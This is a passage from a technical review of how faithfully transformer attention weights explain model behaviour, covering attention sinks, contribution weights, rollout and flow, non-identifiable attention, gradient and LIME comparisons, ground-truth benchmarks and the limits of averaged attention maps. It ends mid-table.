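The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the weight from many other positions but usually carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, background patches are often sinks. A common explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head must distribute all its weight even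 when no token is relevant.

A sink can dominate an averaged map. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average, but its contribution weight averaged 0.142. In a smaller LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, the two figures were 0.632 and 0.243. The contribution figures are signed averages, so they may hide larger effects in opposite directions. (The paper lists exactly the same figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion models, which may be a copying error.)

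The sink also makes attention look more concentrated than it is among the remaining tokens. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone left out the first token, the average attention entropy in LLaMA-3.1-8B more than doubled.

A researcher who leaves out the sink must decide whether to rescale the remaining weights before or after averaging. Suppose that on one referral letter a head puts 0.98 on the sink and 0.02 on the symptom line, and on another it puts 0.20 on the sink and 0.80 on the age line. Rescaling each letter first gives an average of 0.5 for each line. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.02 for the symptom line and 0.98 for the age line. The first method counts both letters equally, even though the head put almost no weight outside the sink on the first letter.

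### When a sink affects the output

Work from 2026 shows that researchers can safely ignore some sinks but not others.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two mechanisms that look the same on an attention map. In one, the sink's value is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. In the other, which they call broadcast, the sink has a value of ordinary size, and the head adds nearly the same vector to many positions. The value vectors tell the two apart. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, its output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*, then

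$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention weight, the output vector has a length of at most 0.01, and every value vector has a length of at most 1, then the sink's value vector has a length of at most 0.063.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. When they overwrote the value of the near-zero sinks with zero, the final representation of the image patches hardly changed. Inserting an ordinary value changed it much more. So did blocking attention to the sink, presumably because the weight then went to tokens with ordinary values. For the broadcast sinks, overwriting the value with zero did substantial damage, while replacing it with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, did much less. These sinks therefore add largely the same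 thing on every image, and an average of their value vectors describes it reasonably well.

Sinks in language models can affect a head's output even when their values are small. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in LLaMA-3.1-8B the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens (cosine about −0.2), while the other tokens' value vectors point slightly the same way as one another (cosine about 0.2). The sink can therefore cancel part of what the other tokens add. For example, if the sink's value is −0.25 and every other value is 1, a head with 0.8 of its weight on the sink outputs zero, while a head with all its weight there outputs −0.25. When the researchers shrank the sink's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose steadily.

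Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. Removing one head with an average sink weight of 0.755 raised performance by 1.36%, while removing another with a sink weight of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91%. The drop is more convincing than the gain, because some small gains will occur by chance when many heads are tested one at a time. It shows that a head which attends mostly to a sink can still contribute to performance.

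Weights can still be useful for prediction. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained to detect false answers from the largest sink weights in each head. It outperformed other attention-based detectors in most tests. The classifier used only weights, but it relied mainly on sinks that also had long value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues caution that these results do not show that sinks cause false answers.

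### Removing the tokens that each measure ranks highest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify important tokens better than plain weights do. They used four open-weight language models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head, they scored every token by its average weight over all later positions, then set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer. If a measure is good, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should harm the model's performance a lot, and zeroing the lowest-ranked ones should harm it little.

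The experiments compared four measures for choosing which tokens to drop: the weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, contribution weights did best for every model at every removal rate. Plain weights did worst. The ranking was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With contribution weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy at higher removal rates on question-answering and reasoning tests, including MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande.

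Adding direction, measured as alignment, made the largest improvement. For tokens after the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Adding length raised this to 58%, and adding alignment instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, the attention weight alone explained 8%, while length and alignment explained 73%. These percentages describe how the contribution weight is built, since it is the product of all three factors. The evidence that it tracks importance comes from the removal tests.

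The main comparison in those tests protected sinks from removal. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. The test counts more damage as evidence of a better measure, so by its own rule, the tokens with the most attention were the ones the models most needed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead take the collapse as proof that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as critical. The results support contribution weights as a measure of which content tokens matter, but they don't settle how to rank sinks.

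The scores in this test are also averages over positions. A token that matters a lot for one later word and not at all for the others gets a low score, so the test doesn't show that contribution weights are accurate for any particular word.

### Tokens and positions in deeper layers

All the measures so far describe one layer, and by that layer the seventh position may no longer stand mainly for the seventh token. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this in BERT on 408 passages. They computed each input token's share of the sensitivity of each position's vector. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

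Using a trained linear map from the last layer back to the input, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token 93% of the time. A vector can therefore identify its original token even when most of its content comes from other tokens. An arrow from position 12 to position 7 in a late layer shows where the head read, but the information it collected there may have come mostly from tokens at other positions.

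Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. They then mix in the residual connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged, by giving it half the weight:

$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\,W^{(l)}+\tfrac12\,I$$

*W* is the averaged attention table and *I* is the table in which every position puts all its weight on itself. Attention rollout multiplies these tables together:

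$$R^{(L)}=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an output position to an input token, then adds up the results for all the paths. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from the output position to that token. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

Suppose that in a two-layer model with two tokens, the second token gives a weight of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to itself in both layers, and the first attends only to itself. After the residual step, the second token's weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Rollout attributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 of the second position to the first token and 0.36 to the second. Flow gives 0.8 for the first token and 0.6 for the second, which do not sum to 1 because the method computes each token's flow separately.

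Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a blank marker and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They then computed the rank correlation between these effects and each attention measure:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
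| 1 | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.26 |
| 3 | −0.11 ± 0.49 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.29 ± 0.39 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |

Rollout and flow were much better in the later layers. Raw attention's mean of 0.29, with a spread of 0.39, implies that it ranked the words in roughly the wrong order for a sizeable minority of sentences. The advantage of rollout and flow almost disappeared in a second test, on a small version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

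Neither method uses value vectors, so both count a large weight on an attention sink as a large transfer of information, even when the sink contributes almost none. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early tokens in models where a position can attend only to earlier ones, unless the researcher corrects for this.

### Different weights with the same output

In the three-token example, weights of 0.2, 0.51 and 0.29 also produce an output of 0.17. The first token now has the smallest weight instead of the largest, but the change has no effect on later layers. The contributions also change, to 0.02, 1.02 and −0.87, so measuring contributions instead of weights does not remove the ambiguity.

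Brunner and colleagues proved that this is a general property of long inputs. Let *T* be the table of value vectors, one row per token. Changing the weights by an amount *ã* leaves the output the same if

$$\tilde a\,T=0,\qquad \textstyle\sum_j\tilde a_j=0,\qquad \tilde a_j\ge-\alpha_j$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the new weights at 1, and the third keeps each weight positive. With *n* tokens and value vectors of *d* entries, at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent changes satisfy the first two conditions. Softmax weights are always positive, so these changes also satisfy the third condition when scaled down enough. BERT's heads use value vectors of 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such changes.

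Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and called the rest effective attention. In BERT's averaged map, this removed the peak on the separator in the middle layers and the peak on punctuation in the last layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) argues that this gives a more accurate picture, but notes that effective weights can be negative or above 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that such numbers are hard to interpret because they are no longer shares. In the three-token example, effective attention is 0.001, 0.026 and −0.039. When values are one-dimensional, effective attention is proportional to them, so it doesn't show how the head divided its weight.

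*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a different objection by counting alternative weights only if the head could have produced them from queries and keys. With its keys fixed, a BERT head can vary its scores in only 64 independent directions, however long the text, so it cannot produce most of the alternatives.

The model did compute the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the proof does not make those recorded values uncertain. A researcher can read them off, but cannot infer from them that the output needed those weights.

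### Attention compared with gradients and perturbations

Researchers also explain predictions with methods that ignore the attention table and measure how the output responds to the input. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived what two such methods compute in a transformer with a single layer that classifies text. For one head, the gradient of the prediction *f* with respect to a token's starting vector *e* is

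$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt d}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^\top q$$

*W_v* and *W_k* produce the values and keys, and *W_ℓ* is the final layer that turns the head's output into a prediction. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value, and the second is the effect of changing its key and therefore its weight. Both contain α, which explains why gradients and attention weights sometimes correlate. But the other factors can make the gradient negative or close to zero for a token with a large attention weight.

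The second method, LIME, removes random sets of words from the text, records the prediction each time and fits a linear model to the results. For a long text in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues showed that the coefficient for the word at position *t* is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\,W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t})$$

where *h* marks the placeholder that stands in for a removed word. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the one that the placeholder would have made. A different placeholder can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

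Lopardo and colleagues use the example sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Both the average and the maximum of the attention weights over the heads ranked "popular" first, unlike every other method they tried. All the methods ranked "questionable" high, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it made the prediction more negative. They conclude that gradients and perturbations are more informative than attention weights. Their formulas apply to a one-layer model without residual connections, and they warn that the results may not hold for deeper models.

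An attention map can be the same on every input and still explain very little. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in slides also titled *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a model that counts how often each letter occurs in a string. Training can lead to two quite different solutions, and in one of them each position puts about 40% of its weight on itself and about 7% on each of the others, whatever the letters are. The averaged map then matches each string's map almost perfectly, but doesn't show which letters the model counted together.

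### How the choice of quantity changes an average

Suppose the three-token head runs on a second prompt with the same weights, but all three values are now 1. Its contributions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its output is 1. The averages over the two prompts are:

| Averaged quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Size of the contribution | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
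| Signed contribution | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Share of the output | 0.56 | 1.28 | −0.83 |

All four rows are correct. The weights are identical on both prompts, so Vig and Belinkov's variability measure would be zero and the averaged attention map would look completely reliable. But the first token's contribution is ten times as large on the second prompt as on the first, and the third token's contribution changes sign.

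The last row ranks the second token highest because it averages shares, and a share is a contribution divided by the output. On the first prompt the contributions almost cancel, so the output is close to zero, the shares are very large, and that prompt dominates the mean. Averaging the contributions first and then dividing by the average output gives 0.66, 0.51 and −0.17, which ranks the first token highest. A researcher who averages contribution weights therefore has to report which of the two calculations she used and how often the output was close to zero.

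## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

Nobody knows which words in a real referral letter a model should have relied on, so nobody can mark its attention map right or wrong. Researchers therefore build tasks in which they decide beforehand which parts of the input matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a map can then be correct. It can match the parts that determine the right answer, or the parts that the trained model uses. These differ whenever the model has learned a shortcut.

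### Counting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave language models a task with an exact rule. The model sees one letter per turn of a conversation, then decides which of two target letters came up more often. Each letter scores +1 if it is the first target, −1 if it is the second and 0 otherwise, and the sign of the total gives the answer. With targets A and B, the sequence A, B, A, K, A gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the answer is A. A target letter counts the same wherever it appears, so the best rule weights every position equally.

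In the main experiment, the researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter except the last. They then ran each trial twice from the same conversation, with the model answering immediately in one run and writing out its reasoning first in the other. A standard trial had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Xue and colleagues also varied the length, the gap between the two counts and the number of irrelevant letters, which made seven conditions with 200 sequences each. They tested seven models and collected about 2,800 answers from each.

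To estimate how much each letter moved the answer, they fitted a regression:

$$y_t=b+\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i\,x_{ti}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here *y* is the difference between the model's final scores for the two targets on trial *t*, and *x* is the value (+1, −1 or 0) for the letter at position *i*. The weight *w* estimates how much a target letter at that position shifted the answer towards that target. The fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep the estimates stable when 40 weights are estimated from about 200 trials.

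Without thinking, the models did little better than guessing, and often worse. The last few letters had a large effect, the first letter had a small one, and the middle of the sequence had very little. With thinking, the answers improved at every length and the weights became nearly equal.

For four of the models, two from Qwen3.5 and two from Gemma 4, the researchers also recorded attention to the original letters from the position that produces the answer. They looked at five layers per model and kept the smallest set of heads that together held at least 90% of the attention to the letters. They chose these heads using half of the trials and measured their attention on the other half. Then they averaged over heads, rescaled each trial so that the attention to its letters summed to 1, and averaged over trials and models. The averaged map has a weak peak at the first letter and a strong one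 at the last, with little attention in between. It has this shape with and without thinking, at 20, 40 and 60 letters.

For direct answers, the averaged map looks like a good guide to how much each letter counts, because it has roughly the same shape as the regression weights. It is a bad guide for answers after thinking, because the letters in the middle then count about as much as the others but still get little attention. A researcher who had checked the map only on direct answers would not have discovered this.

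Single trials suggest that the models counted as they wrote, before the last step. In one 20-letter trial, the smaller Gemma model's attention moved from letter to letter as it wrote out its count, then went through the sequence again as it checked. When it answered, it put part of its attention on the counts and conclusions it had written. The smaller Qwen model did the same without the second pass. The averaged map shows none of this because it covers only the last step, and rescaling it to the original letters removes the written counts.

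Xue and colleagues picked these trials as illustrations. They report that most of the other trials they inspected looked similar, but they don't say how many they inspected. They also did not alter the written counts to see whether the answer changed. The model may have already formed a count while reading, and thinking may only have helped it use that count. The position of the last letter could hold such a count, which would also explain why it receives attention. The researchers think thinking more likely builds the count, and they propose testing this by supplying correct counts or corrupting the model's own.

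The regression also averages over trials, so its even weights do not show that the model counted every letter on any particular trial. A model that overlooked a different letter each time could produce them too. The even weights may also largely reflect the improvement in the answers. In every standard trial the two counts differ by exactly 4, so a model that was always right and always equally confident would get nearly equal weights however it reached its answer.

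In a second experiment, the models played ten 20-letter games in a row without thinking and were told after each one whether they had been right. Over the games, they became more confident but gave less probability to the correct answer. The last letter gained both regression weight and attention, so the two measures moved together here. All the models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger ones may count better without thinking.

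### Sets with known important members

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) tests whether the same model, trained again, gives the same attention map. The networks classified unordered sets of 250 items, with one attention weight per item. The items were random points, handwritten digits or protein measurements from single breast-tumour cells. In the simplest task, a set is positive if it contains at least one important item. In the other two, it must contain both of two important types (AND) or exactly one of them (XOR). The training labels applied only to whole sets, but the researchers knew which items mattered.

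They scored a map by the probability that a randomly chosen important item gets more attention than a randomly chosen unimportant one. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. For each of the nine combinations of task and data, they took the five designs with the best validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times from different random starts.

Attention was often right on average. The mean score lay between 0.69 and 0.84 for eight of the nine combinations and was 0.59 for the ninth. But in 22 of the 45 designs, at least a tenth of the training runs scored below 0.65. Haab and colleagues call these silent failures, because they barely show up in the accuracy. On the simplest task with random points, every run of the chosen designs reached 100% validation accuracy, but the map scores varied widely. For one design trained on digits, the scores of the best and worst maps among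 its most accurate runs differed by 0.83, so the worst map scored at most 0.17 and ranked the items nearly backwards.

In the failed runs the researchers plotted, attention was almost uniform over most items. Such a network can still classify well, because the value vectors of the important items shift the average even when every item has equal weight.

However, a mediocre score does not always mean that the map is unfaithful to the network. The score compares the map with how the data were made, the first of the two senses above. In the simplest task, about half the items in a positive set are important, but one would be enough to make the set positive. A network could therefore rely on a few unmistakable items and ignore the rest. An attention map that picked out only those few would describe the network correctly but score well below 1.

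As a remedy, Haab and colleagues propose training 20 models and averaging their attention on each set. The table gives the percentage of maps that scored badly for four of the nine combinations:

| Data and task | One model | 20 models, same design | 20 models, several designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points, AND | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Random points, XOR | 42.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, AND | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
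| Tumour cells, XOR | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |

This average is taken over models with the input held fixed, so it removes random variation from training but keeps the differences between inputs. It helps a biologist who wants to know which cells matter in a tumour, but is much less useful to a hospital that uses one of the 20 models, because the average does not describe that model, and the model's own attention may be among the failures. Where averaging did not help, the researchers suspect that the models disagreed too much, and they suggest a majority vote instead.

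Attention also does not separate items that count against an answer from items that don't matter. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) used sets of digits whose class depends on whether they contain an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard attention model scored 99.1 out of 100 at telling the classes apart, and its attention scored 86.8 at finding the supporting digits. When low attention was also counted as evidence against the label, the combined score for supporting and refuting digits was only 53.1. Training a second set of attention weights, which stay close to the first but have to weaken the prediction, raised the combined score to 89.7.

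### Images with disconnected regions

A low score in these experiments can mean that the map is wrong or that the model used something unexpected. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removed part of this ambiguity by changing the network in tests on grids of four photographs. An ordinary image classifier takes the whole grid as input, so if a map for the dog in the top-left photograph also highlights a dog in the bottom-right one, the classifier may have used both.

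In their design, called DiFull, each photograph passes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, so any importance a map gives them is wrong. The researchers scored each map by the share of its positive importance that falls in the correct cell, so an even spread would score 0.25. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

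Grad-CAM, a popular method for making saliency maps, failed this test. It computes how fast the class score changes with each internal feature, averages that rate over all positions in the image, and multiplies the average by the feature's strength at each position. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on both butterflies in a grid, and the score responds to it at a rate of 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. The average rate is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both butterflies 0.5. Multiplying the strength by the rate at each position, before any averaging, would give 2 and 0. The covariance error therefore also occurs within the map of a single image.

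*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports the same failure in deeper networks. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average over positions, avoided it. Gradient methods did almost perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. On ordinary grids, when applied to the input pixels, most of these methods placed positive importance outside the correct cell nearly as often as inside it. DiFull also cannot be used to judge a map within the correct cell, because nobody knows which pixels there mattered.

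The grids line up from one image to the next, so the researchers could average maps without warping them. In a method they call AggAtt, they sorted the maps by score and averaged them in six groups: the best 2%, the next 3%, two middle groups of 45% each, the next 3%, and the worst 2%. Most attribution methods behaved consistently across the middle groups and quite differently at the two ends, which a single average would have hidden. RISE, which covers random parts of the image, produced good maps for about half the images and noisy maps for the rest.

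Sorting by score requires knowing the correct region, so AggAtt can't be applied directly to natural images. Its groups can still mix different patterns, since two maps that both score 0.5 may have the other half of their importance in different cells.

### Highlights for answers with a known source

A highlight explanation scores each token of a prompt by its importance. To evaluate these explanations, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used the model's answer to establish whether it had drawn on the prompt or its memory (*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*). One question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The answer in the model's memory is Newport, but the prompt includes a passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used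 its memory.

The framework has four scenarios: a passage that contradicts the model's memory, an irrelevant passage containing a different place name, two contradicting passages, and one of each kind. Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They compared four kinds of highlight:

- Feature ablation replaces each token in turn with a blank and records the change in the answer's score.
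- Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank prompt to the real one.
- The attention method shows the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, finds the head that most favours the given answer over its rival and shows that head's attention.

With two passages, they asked whether the highlights identify the one that the model used, and they measured this in two ways. The group measure compares the rank of a passage's tokens when the model used it with their rank when it used the other passage. The per-instance measure compares the two passages within the same prompt. These can disagree, as invented average ranks show (1 is the most important):

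| Passage the model used | Rank of first passage | Rank of second passage | Passage ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | First |
| Second | 3 | 4 | First |

Each passage moves up by one rank when the model uses it, so the method passes the group test for both. But the method always picks the first passage, so it is wrong whenever the model used the second.

The real results had some of this character. MechLight passed the group test consistently, but no method passed the per-instance test in every case. With long passages, the two attention-based methods tended to favour the first passage, while feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias, so it depends on position more than content. It could come from the models, from the methods or from both. (The per-instance results are themselves averages over prompts.)

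The researchers also measured how high each method ranked the answer word itself, using the mean of 1 divided by the word's rank. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, the median score across models and datasets was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation. Sun and colleagues conclude from the first two figures that the word is often among the top three, but a method that ranked it first on a third of prompts and very low on the rest would score about the same.

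They then read 200 failures, in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five highest-ranked tokens. The highlights often fell on punctuation and words such as "The" in short passages, and on names and descriptions near the answer in longer ones. In all the datasets, some fell on question words. A highlight beside the answer might still mark something the model used to find it. The answer "Ankara" shows which passage the model drew on, but not which words in it.

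### From built tasks to natural ones

Researchers know the correct answer in these experiments because they simplify the task. Sun's team used short answers with a single source and kept only passages that contradict the model's memory, because when the two agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used. But the urgency of a real letter may depend on a symptom, an age and a prescription together, and natural text mixes many tasks.

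Even a perfectly designed dataset determines only what the model should use. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses hand-built networks because an imperfect trained model may not follow the rule behind its data. Other papers infer what a model uses from its accuracy. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), networks identify geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds, with different backgrounds for training and testing. They are right about 99% of the time, and the paper concludes that they must be using the shapes. That is reasonable, but a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map of the whole triangle would then include parts the network didn't use.

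Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the model's use of each part directly. They generate an input from separate parts, generate it again without one of them, and take the change in the output as that part's importance:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

This works cleanly for an artificial bird drawn with or without wings. In a photograph, something has to replace the wings, and the network may react to the replacement. Deletion tests on natural inputs have the same problem. Like any ablation of one part at a time, the measure also misses parts that can substitute for each other.

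Error rates from built tasks do not carry over either. In the experiments by Haab and colleagues, the share of single models with bad maps ranged from 1.3% to 69.3%, depending on the data and the rule. The hospital therefore has good reason to check its own model's attention, but it cannot use these figures to estimate how often that attention will mislead a doctor about a letter.

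## Measurements of attention heads, case by case, in trained language models

Even without a known answer, researchers can measure how far each case lies from a head's average. The best evidence for averages comes from Adler and colleagues, who tried to use heads' average attention to predict what they do and measured where the prediction failed.

### Predicting a token's average vector

Adler and colleagues call their table of average attention from one vocabulary entry to another the corpus mean field. They computed it for each head and the 1,000 most frequent tokens, from up to 2 million tokens of web text, and used it to predict the head's average contribution to token *s*:

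$$P_{st}=\mathbb{E}_s[A_{st}],\qquad \hat z_s=\sum_t P_{st}\,v(c_t)$$

Here *A* is the attention from *s* to all copies of token *t* in one context, *c* is the average vector of *t* at that layer, and *v* turns a vector into a value vector. The prediction leaves out any covariance between weights and values.

To predict the whole network, the researchers started from the vector that the model assigns to each token before the first layer. At each layer, they added the predicted contributions of all the heads and ran the result once through the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The output became the input of the next layer. They needed no text for this, only the table and the model's weights. Finally they compared each predicted vector with the token's measured average vector. They subtracted the mean over all the tokens from both and took the cosine. These are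 the averages over all layers:

| Basis of the prediction | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| How often words occur near each other | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| The token alone, without any context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Average attention of a different, random token | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

Average attention gave the best prediction in all three models, but in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 much of the accuracy comes from the token itself. Running each token through the model by itself gives 0.797 and 0.686, respectively. A numerical instability in Qwen's first layer accounts for part of Qwen's two lowest figures.

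The averages also depend on the corpus. When the researchers predicted GPT-2's average vectors on web text, the cosine was 0.910 using statistics from the same web collection, 0.826 using statistics from books published before 1919, and 0.799 using the token alone. The book statistics therefore preserved only about a quarter of the advantage that average attention gives over the token alone, while statistics from a second collection of web pages preserved nine tenths of it.

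Llama-3.2-3B was an exception. Its average attention predicted each layer well (0.858), but chaining the layers together gave a score that averaged only 0.499 for the whole network. Adler and colleagues traced almost all of this drop to the MLP in one early layer, which amplified the incoming error 17-fold. The Jensen gap was large in this layer, and about 25 of the MLP's 8,192 units accounted for 95% of the excess error.

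### How far single occurrences lie from their average

Everything in that table is a prediction of an average. The vector for "was" in one particular sentence can lie far from the average vector for "was", and Adler and colleagues measured how far. Among the vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer, the identity of the token accounts for 90% of the variance. By the last layer it accounts for about 25%. In Gemma-2 the share falls from 85% to about 15%. (These figures count every coordinate equally, so that a few very large ones do not dominate.)

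If token averages account for 25% of the variance, a single occurrence is typically 87% (√0.75) as far from its token's average as from the average of all tokens. A researcher who knows the exact average vector for "was" in the last layer therefore knows little about the vector for "was" in a particular sentence.

### A prediction for one context

To predict a head's output in a single context, the researchers multiplied the rescaled average weight of each token present by that token's average value vector μ:

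$$\hat z_X=\sum_{t\in X}\hat A_{tX}\,\mu_t$$

A token that occurs twice counts twice, but the order of the tokens doesn't affect the prediction. The deviation on this context is 1 minus the cosine between the head's actual output and the prediction. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The error has two parts:

$$z_X-\hat z_X=\sum_t(A_{tX}-\hat A_{tX})\,v_{tX}+\sum_t\hat A_{tX}\,(v_{tX}-\mu_t)$$

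The first part is unusual routing, where the head gives a token more or less attention than it does on average. The second is contextualised values, where the token's value vector differs from its average because earlier layers have mixed in information from this context.

Suppose a context has two tokens, with predicted weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and average values of 1 and 0. The predicted output is 0.6. The actual weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the actual values are 1 and 2, so the actual output is 1.8. The error is 1.2. Unusual routing accounts for 0.4 of it (−0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2), and contextualised values account for the other 0.8 (0.4 × 2).

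The split depends, however, on which values multiply the change in attention. The formula uses the actual values. If it used the average values instead, and the actual weights in the second part, unusual routing would account for −0.4 and contextualised values for 1.6. The total is the same, but the first part changes sign. A researcher attributing one head's behaviour on one prompt to one of the two sources should compute the split both ways.

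### Early training, when the average is enough

The case for averages is strongest at the beginning of training. Adler and colleagues took 19 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of three Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. In each checkpoint, they replaced the output of every head with the prediction for that context wherever the token being updated was one of the 1,000 most frequent, which covers 65% of positions. They then measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of new text. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It is measured in nats, and one extra nat divides that probability by about 2.7.

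During the first 100 or so training steps, the loss fell by more than three nats, while the replacement changed it by only a few thousandths of a nat. What the models learned in this period did not depend on word order. Their heads still attended almost evenly. At the start of training, attention per occurrence varied across tokens by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with more than 20 by the end.

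An unchanged mean loss could hide lower loss on some tokens and higher loss on others. The mean deviation rules out most of this, because deviations are never negative and so cannot cancel. In the smallest model, it was about 0.07 at the start and stayed near that level over these steps. With a mean of 0.07, no more than about 14% of the individual head outputs can deviate by 0.5 or more, so the average describes most single cases here.

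The gap began to open around step 128 in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. OLMo-2, a different model family, showed the same pattern as far as could be checked from its published checkpoints. After about 100 billion tokens of training, the replacement raised the loss by 2.5 nats in Pythia-1.4B, 2.8 in Pythia-12B and 2.7 in OLMo-2-7B, which typically made the correct next token 12 to 17 times less probable. From 10 billion tokens on, the loss with averaged heads hardly improved while the unmodified models kept getting better, so most of what a model learns after that point is lost when its heads are averaged.

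The size of the deviation is a poor guide to its importance. In the two larger Pythia models, the average deviation peaked in mid-training and then declined, most sharply in the largest model, while the replacement's harm to performance kept increasing.

### Prompts that the model has to learn from

Averages fail worst when the answer depends on a pattern in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Adler and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt in two fully trained models, with 48 to 60 prompts of each kind:

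| Prompt | GPT-2: deviation | GPT-2: added loss | Gemma-2: deviation | Gemma-2: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, then part of them again | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, such as "hot:cold" | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
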